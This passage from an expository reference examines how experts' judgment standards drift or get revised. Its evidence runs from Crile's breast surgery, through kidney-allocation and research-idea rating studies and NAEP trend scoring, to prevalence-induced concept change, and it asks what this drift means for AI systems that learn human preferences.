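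Urban published his survival figures too. Crile pointed out that Urban's patients were selected, and that the Mayo Clinic had done as well with all its operable patients. But Crile later made the same kind of mistake. In 1971 he reported that, among women with no sign of cancer in their nodes, 85% of those who kept their nodes had survived five years, compared with 70% of those whose nodes were removed. He had matched the groups for tumour size and age, and the difference was statistically significant. He took this as support for his idea that healthy nodes help the body fight cancer, but warned that the difference might be due to how surgeons had selected patients. By 1977 he accepted that randomised trials had found no such harm from removing healthy nodes, and he recommended removing at least some of them in most cases to learn whether the cancer had spread. He had been as open about this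 idea as about simple mastectomy, and had supported both with the same kind of data.

Critics were little help in telling a good change from a bad one. Hermann and Proudfit write that the surgical establishment "vilified" Crile and questioned his motives. He recalled that in some hospitals a surgeon had to justify a simple mastectomy or face losing the right to operate there. Those hospitals were defending an operation that nobody had tested in a randomised trial. Urban's critics, who included Crile, were right. Publication did let others compare a surgeon's claims with their own patients' survival, though this could take a decade or more.

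The evidence that Crile told his patients about the choice comes mostly from later years. In *Breast cancer and informed consent* (1972), he argued that surgeons should tell women that no treatment had been shown to give better survival than another. He reported that his own patients, once informed, made different choices. Many older women and women with a family history of the disease wanted the whole breast removed, while many who were single, widowed or divorced preferred to keep part of it. Telling them gave them a say in a risk they would bear, but it could not protect them if his beliefs were mistaken. He also wrote that, for small tumours near the edge of the breast, removing the tumour without radiation had given comparable results in both local recurrence and survival. He was being honest with women who relied on that in 1972, but B-06 later gave good reason to doubt that they could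 safely go without radiation.

Crile's teacher, Jones, is a counterexample of the opposite kind. He was famous for a major operation to remove the rectum, which he referred to as his own. But he also treated nearly a hundred rectal cancers by burning them away with an electric current, mostly in patients who were old and frail or who were doctors or friends. According to Crile, none of these patients died from the procedure, and they survived about as long as similar patients who had the major operation. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't establish that the lesser treatment was as good. Still, Jones may well have had good reason to use it, yet he never wrote or spoke about it.

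## Repeated kidney allocation choices that grew simpler

No two of Crile's patients were identical, so a reader of his operating list would have had to consider whether his patients had changed as well as his standard. Researchers can remove that doubt by showing people the same cases again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Over about a week, many participants came to rely more heavily on a single fact about the patients. The researchers could measure this change in detail, but they could not tell whether these participants had worked out what mattered to them or had grown tired of reading.

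### Sixty pairs of patients in each session

The participants were members of the public and the patients were hypothetical. Eight facts described each patient: years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, chance of rejecting the kidney, number of dependent children, hours of work a week after the operation, obesity, drinking before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes, or about 20 seconds a pair. Participants could do up to five sessions, which were 45 hours apart on average.

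Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts so that people would not recognise the pairs. In one of the easier pairs, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B only 10, but B was ahead on the other seven facts. In the hardest pairs, each patient was ahead on four facts.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover these 404, of whom 132 completed all five sessions. People who found the task tedious were probably more likely to drop out, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

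### Three measures of change

*Response stability* is the share of times a person gave their own more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A on eight of them has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, for an even split.

*Model stability* compares whole sessions. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts choices by giving every fact a weight. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions agreed, with a correction for luck:

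model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

*Model entropy* measures how widely a person's choices spread their reliance over the eight facts. The researchers estimated how much each fact contributed to the fitted model's predictions and scaled these contributions to add up to 1. With *w* standing for each fact's share,

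entropy = −Σ *w* ln *w*

Suppose a participant relies equally on life years, waiting time, dependants and the risk of rejection in her first session, so each has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. By her last session, life years have a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, and the entropy is 0.94. It would be 0 if she used only one fact, and 2.08 if she used all eight equally. Entropy does not depend on which fact dominates, so it would also be 0.94 if the patient's drinking had the 0.7 share instead of life years.

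### Who changed, and how

On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34 to 38% of the time, depending on the number of sessions. Participants were also less consistent if they relied on more facts or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not just random noise, since answers changed more often when people found the choice harder. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less with each other than models fitted to closer sessions.

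The researchers then split the participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Entropy over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started low and fell |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started higher and fell |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest, with little change |

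"Stable" here means only more stable than the typical participant. The two groups with falling entropy make up nearly half the sample, and both put more weight on their most important fact as the sessions went on. The trend was real but modest, with session number accounting for about 5% of the variation in entropy in the larger group and 4% in the smaller.

Both of these groups gave relatively stable answers to the repeated pairs. An agent that checked for drift by comparing a person's answers over time would have found the least drift in the people whose choices were growing simpler. Someone can give much more weight to life years and still choose the same patient in most pairs, because the patient who gains more years often has enough other advantages to have been chosen before.

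By contrast, members of the group that was unstable on both measures kept changing which facts they relied on. The researchers report that the running total of these changes rose steeply over the sessions, but a running total can only go up, so part of the rise comes from how they defined the measure. This group also decided faster than the other group with unstable answers, which may mean its members were less careful.

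People with high entropy may have been weighing many considerations, or they may have been partly guessing. If someone guessed at every pair, a model fitted to those 60 guesses would tend to spread small, meaningless weights across all eight facts, which would also produce high entropy.

### What this did to AI models trained on the choices

Keswani and colleagues trained several AI models to predict people's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. When they trained a small neural network separately on each person's choices, the error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's choices together, but that model predicted every group's choices less accurately than the personal models did.

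The researchers also trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. Such a network is a *snapshot model*, a model of someone's standard that is fitted to one period and not updated afterward. For the most unstable group, its errors increased with time in three of the four tests. Its errors also tended to increase for people who were stable on both measures, but by less.

Even a model that has learned a person's values perfectly will often mispredict their next choice if they answer partly at random. Conversely, a model could predict a tired person's choices very well by learning the shortcut they take rather than their values.

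### Tired, or decided

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling entropy. One is mental fatigue. Comparing eight facts about each of two patients is hard work, and people may save effort by looking mainly at the fact they care about most. The other is that people were still forming their preferences. Few of them probably started with a policy on allocating kidneys, and psychologists have found that people often begin with complicated ways of choosing and simplify them with practice.

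Imagine two participants whose entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.94, as calculated above. One has stopped reading past the line for life years, and if shown a pair in which she had passed over a parent of four, she would want to change her answer. The other has concluded after some thought that a kidney should usually go to whoever will live longest with it. If shown the same pair, he would regret the outcome but stand by his choice. This reference defines her change as erosion and his as revision, even though their choices could be identical for all 60 pairs in every session. Neither needs to have made a conscious decision, so the two cases resemble the editor's forgotten clips and her trained ear.

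Anyone training an AI on people's choices needs to know whether those people got tired or their preferences settled. Keswani and colleagues argue that if people were tired, the change could reasonably be left out, since the AI should match the choices they made when they considered all the facts. If their preferences had settled, the later choices are the better guide. The researchers mention a training method that gives more weight to recent choices. This would work well for the second participant, but an AI trained this way on the first participant's choices would learn to ignore the facts listed after life years.

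A person's priorities might also not have changed at all. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that people who must choose between two options can't report being torn. They simulated people with fixed priorities who, when torn, followed their top priority, or the next one down if the top one favoured neither option. The fitted model overweighted the top priority in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13 on a scale where all the weights add up to 1. The simulation did not cover changes over time, but if a real participant began to use this shortcut more often, the fitted model would become simpler while the person's values stayed the same.

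In the simulation, decisions based on the distorted weights lost only about 1% of the available benefit on average, judged by the simulated person's true priorities. The worst single decision lost 17% of the largest benefit at stake in any choice. An agent that had learned an oversimplified version of someone's values could therefore look reliable for a long time before it encountered a case where the neglected priorities mattered.

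### Why more choices would not settle it

It is natural to hope that a longer record would reveal the cause. Bayes' rule shows why it may not:

odds of fatigue after seeing the choices = odds before × P(choices given fatigue) / P(choices given settled preferences)

If both explanations predict the same choices, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should still think so after a thousand sessions. More choices would give a more precise estimate of how much weight the person puts on life years, but wouldn't show why.

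A longer record would at least have helped at Bedford, because a careful crew and a forgetful one would eventually have produced different records. The two imagined participants would never produce different records as long as they went on choosing under the same conditions.

Better models of the choices have the same limit. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to capture the mental shortcuts that ordinary preference models miss. Such a model might show that a person now looks only at life years, but people can use that shortcut because they are tired or because they have decided to. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own data, writing that the mechanisms are "difficult to decipher at an individual level, even with longitudinal choice data".

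A more specific theory of fatigue might do better. The sessions were short and nearly two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have lifted between them. If such tiredness were simplifying people's choices, they would use more facts at the start of each session than at the end. The entropy figures can't show this because the researchers fitted one model to each whole session. Splitting the sessions in half would leave only 30 choices from which to estimate eight weights, very few for one person, though a pattern might appear across a group. Even then, boredom with the study or a habitual shortcut could carry over between sessions and look just like a settled preference.

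### Evidence of other kinds

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to vary how tired people are. Researchers could give some participants, chosen at random, a session of ten pairs after a long break and ask them to take their time. If the neglected facts regained their influence, fatigue would be the likelier cause. If the choices stayed simple, that would count against fatigue but not against habit, since the editor who forgot about the audio clips would not start opening them again just because she was rested.

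The study's attention checks could not show whether participants were still reading every fact about the patients. Each check paired a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney with one who would gain many years and had no risk of rejection. The researchers discarded sessions with a wrong choice on these checks, which removed the most careless answers. But a participant who had stopped reading everything except life years would have passed. A better check would make the patients nearly equal on the fact the participant relies on most, and give one of them an extreme value on a fact the participant ignores.

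People tend to decide more slowly when two options seem close, and *Time Will Tell* (2018), an economics paper, shows that under certain conditions response times can help recover preferences from noisy choices. But response times are ambiguous evidence of whether an expert has revised a standard or let it erode, because both someone who has settled on a rule and someone who is skimming will choose faster.

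Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they can't decide. In their simulations, this avoided the distortion from forced choices and sped up learning, so that a few tens of questions were often enough. They acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding, in which case fatigue would be hard to detect here as well.

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. A later part of this reference considers how far to trust the answers. In the kidney study, researchers asked once, at the end, and only those who had finished all five sessions. Participants scored how much each fact had influenced them, and the researchers compared these scores with the fitted weights. The scores and weights differed most in the two groups whose choices had grown simpler. People in these groups still said several facts mattered, although their choices reflected very few.

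That is what one would expect if participants were falling short of a standard they still held, so it slightly favours fatigue. But the evidence is weak. The difference between groups was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers used people's rankings of the facts or their written descriptions of their strategy. Participants may also have listed facts they thought a fair person ought to consider. The researchers hadn't asked them after the first session, so there was no earlier account to compare.

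Asking people for their reasons can also change their answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by members of the same group, two participants changed their minds about whether dependants should count when the interviewer asked them why. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found herself using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Her choices alone would have shown that she had begun to give working hours more weight, but not her reason.

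Even a full explanation would not settle whether the change was an improvement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems and changing preferences, argues that designers can't decide which changes to follow without taking some position on which ones are improvements. Suppose the second participant had decided, after careful thought, to give kidneys to whoever could work the longest hours. His preference would be as stable and sincere as before, but many people would deny that he had good reason for it.

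### How far this applies to experts

Unlike a working professional, the participants were new to the task, so they were quite plausibly still forming their preferences. A transplant doctor who has weighed such cases for twenty years has already had time to form hers. If her choices suddenly became simpler, one would look for another reason, such as new evidence about which patients benefit or a heavier workload.

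The participants' answers also had no real consequences, so someone who skimmed these hypothetical patients might read every line about a real one. The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, long enough for people to get bored or find a rule they like, but much too short to show the kind of slow change that took years at NASA.

Unlike Crile, the participants never found out what happened to anyone they chose, so they could revise a standard only by thinking about it. The researchers also had no survival figures to help them judge whether the simpler choices were better.

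## Scientists who rated the same research idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to judge ideas in their own fields, so the participants had more relevant experience than those in the kidney study. Each of the 63 participants filled in two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Twenty-one were faculty members, and the others were postdoctoral fellows, graduate students and research staff.

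Each survey contained seven research ideas. An AI system had generated six of them, and the researchers chose six different ones for the second survey. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same in both surveys. Participants gave every idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and how easily someone could carry it out.

### The idea that stayed the same

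The repeated idea is an *anchor item*, an unchanged case that someone judges again at a later date. Without one, a rise in an expert's scores has at least two explanations, since the work may have improved or the expert may have become more generous. Roughly,

change in score = change in the work + change in the judge + chance

For an anchor item the first term is zero, so any change in its score must come from the judge or from chance.

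Zhang and colleagues took each participant's anchor from a recent paper close to the participant's own research but written by someone else. A language model summarised the paper in the same format as the AI-generated ideas, and the ideas appeared in random order. Participants did not know that they would see one idea twice. Each had only one anchor because the researchers worried that a longer survey would discourage people.

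An anchor's correct score can change as the field advances, even if its wording stays the same. If another laboratory publishes something similar, the idea should get a lower score for originality. Three weeks leaves little time for this, but an agent that reused the same anchors for five years would have to allow for it.

### How much one person's score moves by chance

The *test-retest reliability* of the overall scores was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. About 59% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between participants, each of whom judged their own anchor. The other 41% came from participants scoring the same idea differently the second time.

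Reliability can be converted into points on the rating scale. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between a score someone gives and the average they would give if they could judge the idea afresh many times:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

In this study it was 1.585 points. A comparison of two scores contains the error of both, which makes the typical chance difference √2 times as large, or 2.24 points. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that amount, which gives the *smallest detectable change* for one person:

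1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

This threshold is so large for a ten-point scale that a researcher could rate an idea 6 in the first survey and 10 in the second without passing it.

Suppose an agent sees one expert's score for an anchor rise from 6 to 8. If chance differences follow a bell curve, the score of an expert whose standard had not changed would still shift by two points or more, up or down, over a third of the time. The rise is about 1.5 times as likely if her standard has loosened by two points as it is if nothing has changed, so an agent that had put the chance of such a loosening at 10% should raise it to about 14%. The agent has no good reason to start accepting weaker work or to tell her that she has become lenient, but it also can't conclude that her standard is steady, because a real change of two points would be just as hard to detect.

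Averaging over more anchors would let an agent detect smaller changes. If the errors are independent, averaging over *n* anchors divides the smallest detectable change by √*n*, so the agent would need about five anchors to detect a change of two points and about twenty to detect a change of one. Errors made on the same afternoon are probably not independent, because a good mood could raise every score, so it would be better to spread the anchors over several days.

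Some of this "error" may be real change. Over three weeks, some participants may have reconsidered their anchor and come to like it more, and others less. These changes would largely cancel out in the average but would still lower the reliability. Two scores per person aren't enough to distinguish such changes from chance. Asking for a second score within the same session, as the kidney study did with its repeated pairs, better shows how much someone's scores vary when their standard has had no time to change.

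The figure of 4.4 points is also specific to this task. Early research ideas are hard to judge, and an editor deciding whether a quotation matches a recording would probably be far more consistent. But people can be inconsistent even on judgments that seem easy. The participants' two ratings of the same text for clarity, which covered grammar and word usage, agreed only slightly better than chance (0.285, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figure for originality was 0.60. The clarity figure may be low partly because there were only three possible ratings, and this measure can be low when most people choose the same one.

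### Whether the researchers became more lenient

The paper's title says that judgment drifts, and the average score for the anchor rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.121). If there were no real shift, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.0, so the researchers as a group may have become a full point more generous, or not more generous at all.

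An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim. It excluded three people as extremely inconsistent and reported a rise of 0.61 points among the other 57, with *P* = 0.005. The revised version keeps all 63 and reports the results under seven rules for removing outliers. The rise ranges from 0.31 to 0.48 points and is significant under only one rule.

A few people account for most of these differences. Several of the rules remove only one participant, which lowers the average rise from 0.44 to 0.31, so that person must have raised their score by about nine points. The rule that gives a significant result removes that person and two others, who together lowered their scores by about ten points. Any of the three may have misread the scale or had a good reason to change their mind. Discarding the largest changes doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate revisions, so an agent that cleaned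 its records this way might discard the clearest revision it had observed.

Other results in the study give little support to the idea that raters grew steadily more lenient. If standards had been loosening week by week, people with a longer gap between surveys should have shown a larger rise in scores, but the length of the gap made no significant difference. A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both surveys, giving 168 repeated ratings. Their scores rose by an average of only 0.13 points, which was also well within what chance could produce. Zhang and colleagues included this group to check whether familiarity with the survey raised scores, but it is also a small second test for drift.

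The researchers also tested whether the scientists' priorities had changed. They fitted a model that predicted overall scores from the eight criteria and compared the weight on each criterion between the surveys. No weight differed significantly. Many of the kidney participants, by contrast, had come to rely more on one fact. The data were noisy enough to hide modest changes in the weights, but nothing suggests that the scientists had begun to care about different things.

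So the study is good evidence that one scientist's score for an idea is unreliable, but weak evidence that scientists' scores move in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues now call the reliability result their "primary, robust finding". They would have needed about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44 points amid this much noise.

### An AI system that seemed to improve

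The study also tested whether an AI system that learns from experts' ratings gets better at producing ideas they like. For each participant, the system generated 100 candidate ideas by combining the person's recent work with highly cited papers, some of them from other fields. A language model then scored the candidates on the same eight criteria. For the first survey, the researchers chose the top six using weights they had set by hand.

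They then tuned the scoring to match the ratings that 41 faculty members gave in the first survey. One step moved the model's score on each criterion closer to the human ratings, and another fitted each criterion's weight in the overall score. The tuned system picked six ideas from the same candidates for the second survey.

Participants scored the new selection 0.29 points higher on average than the old one, but the score for the anchor, which nobody had improved, rose by 0.44 points over the same period. Many studies would have reported only the first result and called it an improvement.

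The correction is called a *difference-in-differences*:

corrected gain = (change in score for AI ideas) − (change in score for the anchor)

Say a researcher gives the AI ideas an average of 5.0 in the first survey and 5.8 in the second, a rise of 0.8 points. Her score for the anchor, an idea that did not change, goes from 6 to 7, so the corrected gain is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Across all the participants, the corrected gain was −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. The tuning may have helped a little, done nothing or made the ideas worse.

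In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues concluded that tuning to one snapshot of human judgment produced gains that were real at first and then disappeared as standards moved. That doesn't necessarily follow from their numbers. If everyone had become more generous by the same amount, the ranking of the ideas would be unchanged, and the same six candidates would still be the best. A system tuned to the first survey would go out of date only if people's priorities had changed, and the researchers found no sign of that. It is at least as likely that the tuning never helped much. According to the earlier version, it raised the correlation between the system's scores and the first-survey ratings from 0.19 to 0.32, which is still weak. The system had also learned from the faculty members' pooled ratings, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that learns one person's standard.

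The correction assumes that whatever raised the anchor's score would have raised the AI ideas' scores equally. But participants had seen the anchor before, and the AI ideas were a new selection. If people like an idea more on a second reading, subtracting the anchor's rise overcorrects. Scores rose only slightly in the group that saw everything twice, which suggests this effect is modest, but that group was too small to rule it out.

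An agent working with one expert could easily do more harm than good by subtracting the shift in a single anchor's score, because that score typically moves by 2.24 points through chance alone. If it happened to rise by two points, the agent would mark down everything the expert had approved since, and might conclude that its own work was getting worse when neither the work nor her standard had changed.

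### How testing programmes check their markers

Organisations that run large examinations have a similar problem when they compare written answers from different years. If average marks rise, either the pupils wrote better answers or the markers were more generous. The usual check is *trend scoring*, in which current markers score a sample of unaltered answers from an earlier year. In 2020, for instance, markers rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what schoolchildren in the United States know. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, from the American government's education statistics agency (NCES), records this rescoring.

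The main advantage over the Duke study is the number of anchors. NCES's *t statistics* divides the average difference between the new and old marks by its standard error. If the result is above 1.5 or below −1.5, marking stops until the supervisors have dealt with the difference, usually by discussing answers with the markers or retraining them. Suppose markers rescore 400 old answers, the new marks are 0.05 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6 / √400 = 0.03, and the statistic is 0.05 / 0.03, or about 1.7, so an average shift of a twentieth of a point would be enough to stop the marking. However, with large samples, the rule raises a false alarm about 15% of the time.

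Two NAEP markers often score the same answer differently in the same year, so some disagreement between years is to be expected. NCES asks that agreement between years come within 8 percent of the earlier year's agreement between markers for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent for questions worth four to six. An agent could similarly start by measuring how often its expert disagrees with herself from one day to the next.

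The agent's choice of old cases also matters. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the choice of old answers alone can make markers look more lenient, more severe or unchanged. Low marks are partly bad luck, so answers picked for their low marks will tend to score higher the next time. With reliability of 0.586, an item that first scored 3 points below average should score about 1.8 points below average when judged again. If an agent built its anchors from such items, its expert would seem to soften by about 1.2 points even if she had not changed. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend taking old answers with the same original mark and comparing their new marks with the second marks that other markers gave such answers at the time.

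*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019) describes a study by the company's researchers Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, who followed marking in a testing programme across several American states from 2016 to 2018. They found that mathematics marking was fairly stable and that marking of short English answers became slightly more severe. For essays, markers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed pupils' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. In another testing programme, however, *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* found that adjusting for differences between markers changed which pupils counted as proficient in writing. There, too, markers had not become consistently more severe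 or more lenient.

Long-running comparisons are also less reliable when they rest on too few tasks. Education Week (2000) reported that the board in charge of NAEP had thrown out its long-term writing results, which went back to 1984, because they depended on only five or six tasks. The problem was in the statistical model that turned marks into scores, not in the markers' standards. But officials had relied on those few tasks for well over a decade before they found the errors.

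### Better or worse

Trend scoring can show that a testing programme's markers have changed, but not whether the new markers are better judges than the old ones. Programmes seldom need to know this, because they want marks from different years to mean the same thing and can adjust the new marks or retrain the markers to achieve this. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* says that when programmes make such adjustments, it is typically irrelevant whether the quality of the marking went up or down.

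An agent can't ignore why an expert's standard has changed. If it treated an expert as NAEP treats its markers, it would always hold the earlier standard, and it would have pulled Crile back to radical mastectomy. If a researcher's average score for twenty anchors has risen by two points, too much to be chance, she may have read new work showing that ideas of this kind succeed more often than she thought. Or she may have read so many poor proposals that a mediocre one now looks good. Her anchor scores would be the same in both cases.

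Testing programmes have another tool that comes closer to answering the question. Patz et al. (2002) distinguish anchor papers from "check-sets", papers that experts have marked in advance. Anchor papers show whether markers are consistent from year to year, while check-sets show whether they are accurate, as long as the experts were right. Palermo and colleagues used papers that experts had already marked, so they could tell whether marks had changed over time and whether they were too high or too low by the experts' standard.

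The magazine editor could have a check-set too. Her assistant could ask her to edit articles containing both accurate and inaccurate quotations that someone has already checked against the recordings. If she caught as many misquotations as she did when she opened every clip, that would be good evidence that she has a trained ear. The Duke researchers had nothing comparable to the recordings. Zhang and colleagues measured how good the ideas seemed to scientists, and finding out how good they actually were would have meant carrying them out.

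## Laboratory studies of standards that shift unnoticed

The Duke scientists' scores for similar ideas did not clearly rise or fall between the two surveys. Psychologists have produced a clear shift within a single session by changing the mix of cases that people judge. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when one kind of case became rare, people began to count borderline cases as examples of it. They call this *prevalence-induced concept change* (prevalence is how common something is).

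### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students each judged 1,000 coloured dots. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For the first 200 dots, everyone saw about equal numbers from the purple and blue halves of the range. About half the students saw that mix throughout. For the rest, the share from the blue half fell to 40% at dot 201, 28% at dot 251, 16% at dot 301 and 6% from dot 351 to the end.

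The students with the steady mix called the same colours blue at the end as at the start. Those who saw few blue dots called more of the in-between colours blue in the last 200 trials than in the first 200. The colours had not changed, so the students were judging them differently.

A second version used 800 computer-generated faces and 48 students, who had to decide whether each person was a threat. Threatening faces became rare on the same schedule as the blue dots, and students began to see threats in the kinds of faces they had earlier judged harmless.

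The version closest to expert work involved research ethics. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board, which decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people. Each student read 240 short proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from about 350 American adults. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps, and was about 4% from proposal 169 onwards. These students rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 proposals than in the first 48, while the students whose mix stayed the same did not.

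An agent that tracked only how often a reviewer rejected proposals could get the direction of such a change wrong. For example, a reviewer might read 40 unethical, 40 ambiguous and 40 ethical proposals, and reject all the unethical ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 52 rejections. A year later, she reads 4 unethical, 58 ambiguous and 58 ethical proposals, and rejects all the unethical ones and half of the ambiguous ones. Her total falls to 33, so she appears to have become more lenient, although she has become stricter about ambiguous proposals.

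Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the standard. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Similarly, an editor choosing the best five pitches each month should adjust her standard to the pitches available. But she should keep it fixed when checking a quotation against a recording, because the quality of last month's quotations has no bearing on whether this one is accurate.

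### Warnings, instructions and payment

Levari and colleagues ran four more experiments with dots to see what would stop the effect. The last column of the table describes the students for whom the mix of dots changed.

| What the researchers varied | Students | Dots each | In-between dots by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first experiment) | 21 | 1,000 | Called blue more often |
| Warned students that blue dots would become less common | 39 | 1,000 | Called blue more often |
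| Told some students to answer consistently, and offered some of these a bonus | 91 | 800 | Called blue more often in every group |
| Cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% at once | 37 | 800 | Called blue more often |
| Raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% | 22 | 1,000 | Called blue less often |

In the experiment with payment, the five most consistent students would each receive ten dollars, and the offer helped somewhat. The researchers measured how far each group's pattern of change differed from that of students with a steady mix. The difference was 22.0 for students with no special instruction and about 30% smaller, at 15.3, for those who were told to be consistent and offered the bonus. For students who were told to be consistent but not offered the bonus, it was 27.8. With only about 23 students in each group, that increase over no instruction may not mean much, but it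 gives no reason to think that asking an expert to stay consistent will keep her consistent.

These students could not hold their standard steady when they tried, which suggests they did not notice it moving. Anyone who had noticed would presumably have corrected for it, at least when there was money to be won. But this evidence is indirect, because Levari and colleagues don't report asking the students whether they thought their idea of blue had changed. A small chance of winning ten dollars also may not have been enough to make them concentrate through 800 dots.

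When the share of blue dots dropped suddenly from 50% to 6%, students changed what they called blue about as much as when it dropped gradually. So this kind of drift doesn't depend on the change being too slow to notice.

### Stricter or laxer

In the face and ethics experiments, judges became stricter as bad cases became rare. When standards erode, an expert becomes more lenient and accepts work she would once have rejected. The nearest evidence for that is the experiment in which blue dots became common and students grew less willing to call an in-between dot blue. If faulty work has the same effect as blue dots, an editor who receives more poor copy over time will stop seeing the faults in mediocre copy. This is an inference, because Levari and colleagues did not test how people judge faces or proposals as bad ones become more common.

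One argument for the inference is that every dot was either blue or not blue, so purple dots became common as blue ones became rare. The first experiment can equally be described as showing that students became choosier about what counted as purple as they saw more purple dots. If judgments of quality are as symmetrical as judgments of colour, seeing more bad work should make people choosier about what counts as bad. But they may not be symmetrical. A member of an ethics board might think it much worse to approve a harmful study than to reject a harmless one, and so stay strict however many bad proposals arrive.

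The inference fits what happened at NASA, where engineers accepted more damage to O-rings as it became common. But they argued from precedent in written analyses, which is enough to explain their decisions without any shift in perception.

### Why the mix of cases matters

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss an influential explanation called *range–frequency theory*. It holds that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among them. In its simplest form,

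judgment = *w* × (position in the range) + (1 − *w*) × (share of cases that rank lower)

where *w* is the weight on the range. Put the dots on a scale from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), give the two parts equal weight, and suppose that a student calls a dot blue if the result is above 0.5. A dot at 45 is 0.45 of the way along the range. With an even mix, 45% of the dots are less blue, so the result is 0.45 and the student calls it "not blue". Once only 6% of dots come from the blue half, about 85% of them are less blue than this one. The result rises to 0.65, and the student calls the same dot blue.

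The formula also predicts that standards can loosen. With an even mix, a dot at 60 scores 0.60 and counts as blue. If 94% of dots came from the blue half, only about 25% would be less blue than this one, and its score would fall to 0.42. So if the theory holds for faults in written work, a fault that an editor would normally reject could seem minor beside many worse ones.

A later result supports this account. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari reported in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared when he also widened the range of the rare category, so that in-between cases kept the same relative position. If the adjustment happens automatically, the theory would also explain why instructions failed. It is less clear whether the category itself changes permanently or only looks different alongside the current cases. If the shift is temporary, an expert's old standard should return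 when her usual mix of work does. An agent that had followed the shift would then have learned a standard that she held only while the mix was unusual.

Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a simple AI model would shift in the same way. They trained a small neural network to sort numbers into high and low categories, and made high numbers rare halfway through training. The network was accurate and unbiased on an even mix. On a mix with few high numbers, it classified virtually all the low numbers correctly but only 61% of the high ones. It therefore favoured the common category, whereas people favour the rare one.

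If an agent built like this worked beside an expert while bad work was becoming rare, the expert might grow stricter as the agent began to let faults through. This extrapolates a long way from a tiny network trained on correct labels, and today's large language models may well behave differently. Still, designers can't assume that a model exposed to the same cases as an expert will drift in the same direction.

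People don't always favour the rare category. When they search images for a rare target, they usually become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In a conference poster, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compares the two findings and asks what part feedback plays. A doctor checking scans in which tumours have become rare might therefore miss more of them, or start to see them in healthy tissue. The students judging dots had no feedback, because there is no correct answer to whether a borderline dot is blue. Many professionals learn of some of their mistakes, so we can't assume that their judgments would shift as the students' did.

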